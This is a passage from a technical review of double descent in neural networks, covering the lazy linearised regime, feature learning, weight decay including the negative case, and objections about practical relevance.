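The first of these accounts implies that small networks should show the pattern as well as large ones. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found it only in convolutional networks wide enough to fit their noisy CIFAR-10 training set. Narrower networks showed no second fall within 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data), but one could occur later, so this result does not strictly contradict the first account.

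The number of descents alone does not identify the mechanism. *Multiple Descents in Deep Learning as a Sequence of Order-Chaos Transitions* (2025) studied an LSTM, a network that feeds its state back into itself at each step of a sequence. The test loss rose and fell many times during training as this feedback switched between stable and chaotic behaviour. The cycles disappeared with a small learning rate, a small model or plain stochastic gradient descent. Regression with fixed features has no such feedback, so this result neither supports nor contradicts the linear theory.

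Yilmaz and Heckel varied weight decay in deep networks. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, test error dipped twice as weight decay increased, both for a five-layer convolutional network and for ResNet-18. The convolutional network also had two shallower dips on CIFAR-100 with correct labels. One dip on CIFAR-10 was near the weight decay that practitioners normally use, and a much larger value gave a similar error. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave a single U-shaped curve, with the lowest error at a rate of 0.4.

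### When a network behaves like a linear model

Let θ hold all p weights of a network, let θ₀ hold their starting values, and let J(x) hold the derivative of the output with respect to each weight at the start. If the weights move only a little during training, then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J(x)·(θ − θ₀).

This is linear regression on the tangent-kernel features J(x), with coefficients θ − θ₀ that start at zero. The earlier formulas for ridgeless regression therefore apply when the network is trained on squared error, with the covariance of J(x) as the feature covariance. Researchers call this the lazy regime.

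A very wide network is lazy because each weight needs to change only slightly for the output to change a lot. In Adlam and Pennington's experiment, the trained networks and kernel regression had visibly different errors, and the gap shrank at large widths. The two error curves nevertheless had the same shape, with features at both transitions. The peaks may therefore stay in the same positions somewhat outside the regime where the theory is accurate.

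The first term, f(x; θ₀), is the untrained network's random prediction, which has no counterpart in ordinary regression. Training cancels it at the training samples but only partly elsewhere, leaving an error. In their kernel simulations, Adlam and Pennington found that subtracting the initial output changed the loss markedly, and they suggest that this error may often dominate in wide networks. Averaging networks with different starting weights also reduces the error, which may partly explain why averaging helps so much in practice. Wilson and Izmailov, cited in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, observed that averaging several networks can remove the double-descent peak altogether.

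Weight decay pushes a network out of the lazy regime because it pulls the weights towards zero, whereas the ridge penalty of the linearised model pulls them towards their starting values θ₀. After a time of about 1/λ, weight decay alone would shrink the starting weights by a factor of e, which is not a small movement. Yilmaz and Heckel show that the linear approximation holds only if the singular values of the derivative matrix are large compared with λ. In that case the penalty has almost no effect, so the curve of test error against weight decay cannot have two dips. Their linear theory of the dips is therefore only an analogy for networks, although their two-layer experiment with separate penalties supports it.

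### What changes when the features are learned

In the lazy regime, the feature covariance is fixed before training starts. Outside it, training strengthens the features that help predict the target, which changes the feature variances. The linear theory places a peak where the sample size matches the number of directions whose variances lie above a gap. If the variances depend on the sample size and the training time, the theory does not give a fixed position for the peak.

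D'Ascoli and colleagues found that random-feature models on MNIST images, reduced to 100 pixels, still had peaks at n = d and n = p. Networks trained on images instead had high test loss over a broad region below n = d. Their second peak moved to larger n as training continued, because longer training lets a network fit more samples exactly and so shifts its interpolation threshold.

For tanh networks, they also report two separate peaks late in training, at about n = d/32 and n = d/100. They attribute these to the uneven covariance of the images, by analogy with linear regression on features of unequal variance, but do not compare the positions with gaps in that covariance. The supplement describes the inputs as MNIST images with 196 pixels but refers to CIFAR-10 in the results. With 196 inputs, the peaks would be at about 6 and 2 training samples, too few to show much about learning from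 images. With full-size CIFAR-10 images, they would be at about 97 and 31. Either way, this is weak evidence that natural images produce several peaks at useful sample sizes.

Feature learning aligns the features with the target, which is one of the conditions for a negative optimal penalty. But it also makes the strong directions stronger relative to the implicit penalty, which leaves less shrinkage to undo. In the earlier common-spike example, the ridgeless fit recovered 80% of the coefficient and missed 4% of the signal variance. If training raised the variance of the signal direction from 1 to 10 and left the implicit penalty at 0.25, the fit would recover about 98% of the coefficient and miss only 0.06% of the signal variance. A negative penalty could then improve the fit very little.

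No exact theory covers this regime for general deep networks. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* gives a bound that separates possible contributions to the loss, but not a tight formula for the risk. *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage, not Overfitting* (2025) proves that multilayer networks have a peak at the interpolation threshold when the penalty is on the products of weights along each path from input to output. The proof covers only that peak. The paper also finds that, as in ridge regression, no single penalty suits every width.

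### Training choices that flatten the peaks

Most practical training uses early stopping, weight decay or both, and in the linear theory each lowers the peak at n = p. Yilmaz and Heckel found that early stopping removed the double descent that appears as weight decay varies, and that tuned weight decay removed the double descent that appears over training time. They also found that using both gave a lower test error than either alone.

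Data augmentation has less predictable effects. In *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent*, adding shuffled copies of the data created extra peaks in linear regression. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, ResNet-18 networks trained with augmentation on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels still showed double descent over width, but no extra peaks. The absence of extra peaks is consistent with the earlier point that ordinary augmentation, which reuses the original label, gives the fit less noise to amplify.

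The loss function also matters. Image classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Once a network classifies every training sample correctly, it can keep lowering this loss by scaling up its output, so no finite best fit exists and the formula with 1/sⱼ does not apply.

The threshold is also lower for classification, because a linear classifier can separate n randomly labelled points once p exceeds about n/2, whereas fitting n arbitrary numbers exactly requires p to reach n. Finally, classification error cannot diverge as squared error does, because it cannot exceed 100%.

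### Negative weight decay

Textbooks do not consider negative weight decay. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), for example, defines the weight decay constant as a non-negative number chosen on validation data. In linear regression with p below n, the penalised loss still has a minimum when λ is slightly negative, but in a nonlinear network it has none, regardless of the number of training samples.

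With tanh units, a negative penalty λ‖θ‖² can drive the total loss to minus infinity, because every unit's output lies between −1 and 1 and the first-layer weights can grow without limit while the training loss stays bounded. With ReLU units, multiplying all the weights into a unit by a positive c and dividing the weights out of it by c leaves every prediction unchanged. The squared norm of the weights grows like c², so the penalised loss again has no lower limit.

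Gradient descent would therefore never converge. With a step size of 0.1 and a weight decay of −0.0005, each step multiplies the weights by 1.00005, in addition to the update from the data. Over 100,000 steps, a weight that the data do not constrain grows by a factor of about 150.

Theoretical analyses of neural networks usually require a positive penalty. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent* (2026) adds a strictly positive weight decay because gradient descent on the training loss alone may not reach a global minimum.

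Even without these problems, a negative weight decay might not undo shrinkage. In ridge regression the penalty acts directly on the size of the predictions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) found in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* that weight decay in networks works in three other ways, depending on the optimiser and architecture. It can raise the effective learning rate, limit how strongly the output responds to the input, or reduce the damping in second-order optimisers.

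The first mechanism is easy to see in a layer followed by batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output to a standard size. Doubling the layer's weights then leaves the predictions unchanged but halves the gradient, so at the same learning rate each step changes the layer's function a quarter as much. A negative weight decay would make the weights grow, which would slow the layer's learning without enlarging the predictions.

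*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that weight decay lowers the rank of the weight matrices. Moderate rank reduction roughly coincided with a smaller gap between training and test performance, but too much weight decay made the weights collapse. Over-shrinkage does happen in networks, but the first remedy is a smaller positive weight decay.

The direct evidence for a negative optimal penalty in neural networks is one figure in the paper by Wu and Xu. According to its caption, vanishing or negative regularisation can help in certain two-layer networks. The main text does not describe the data or the size of the networks, but it identifies one of the curves as random-features regression, in which the first layer stays fixed and the fitted problem is linear. The figure supports extending the linear result to random features, as the theory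 would suggest, but provides little evidence about networks in which all the weights are trained.

At least three ways of using a negative penalty in a network could avoid the missing minimum. One is to apply it to the linearised model through the dual formula, which corresponds to pushing the weights away from θ₀ instead of away from zero. Another is to stop training early, as in Zhao's method for linear regression. A third is to keep the trained features and refit only the last layer by ridge regression. The last layer usually has fewer features than there are training cases. For example, the standard ResNet-18 has 512 last-layer features and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Wu and Xu proved that the best penalty is then never negative if training and test cases come from the same linear model. A case for a negative penalty on the last layer would need more features than training cases,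 or a change between training and test data.

### Do the peaks matter in practice?

Wilson argues that double descent is not special to neural networks and needs no new theory of learning. Wilson compares ResNet-18 with a linear model that has many weakly informative features. In both, the test loss peaks and then falls as the model grows. Effective dimensionality, the number of parameter directions that the training data determine well, also rises up to the interpolation threshold in both models and falls beyond it. Wilson attributes this fall to a growing volume of flat solutions, which fit the data without depending on precise parameter values, and notes that long-standing generalisation bounds based on how far a model can be compressed describe the same behaviour.

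The comparison is good evidence that a single peak can occur without anything specific to neural networks. As the LSTM example makes clear, it does not show that every peak in a network has the same cause as in linear models. Wilson also lists representation learning, the learning of features from data, among the things that set neural networks apart. The linear theory of extra peaks and negative penalties is least reliable when features are learned.

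Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) raise a stronger objection in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*. They classify double descent as an edge case, a surprising effect that rarely appears in real applications. They point out that scaling studies, which measure how performance changes with model and data size, generally show no double descent for language models or for vision transformers (image models built on the same architecture as language models). They suggest that regularisation in ordinary training, whether explicit or from early stopping and stochastic gradient descent, may explain why.

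They argue that researchers should use the effect to test broader theories rather than explain it for its own sake. As examples of lasting value, they cite rules for setting learning rates layer by layer, which came out of work on double descent over training time, and a re-examination of the bias-variance trade-off.

The absence of peaks in scaling studies is weaker evidence against the linear theory than it first appears. Wilson notes that many language models have too few parameters to be overparametrised. For such models, the linear theory also predicts no peak as the data grow, at least with samples from a single population. Scaling studies also tend to change size by large factors. In the isotropic example with 100 samples, a study of only 50 and 200 parameters would find excess risks of 1.0 and 1.5 and miss the infinite peak between them. Both points explain why large language models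 would avoid the peaks, so neither supports the claim that the peaks matter for these models.

The claim that appropriate regularisation removes double descent holds better for tuned penalties than for fixed ones. In the experiments on final ascent, doubling the weight decay added a new rise. The peak in ResNet-18 remained under data augmentation, and the two dips as weight decay varied appeared on CIFAR-100 with correct labels. The first two cases used artificially wrong labels, and all three used small image benchmarks.

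The practical problem is clearest when choosing how long to train. Stephenson points out that a network whose error falls a second time needs long training to benefit, and that stopping when the validation error first rises can leave a worse model. As with a penalty curve that has two dips, the remedy is to search the whole range, here of training times, which takes computing time but requires no theory of the peaks.
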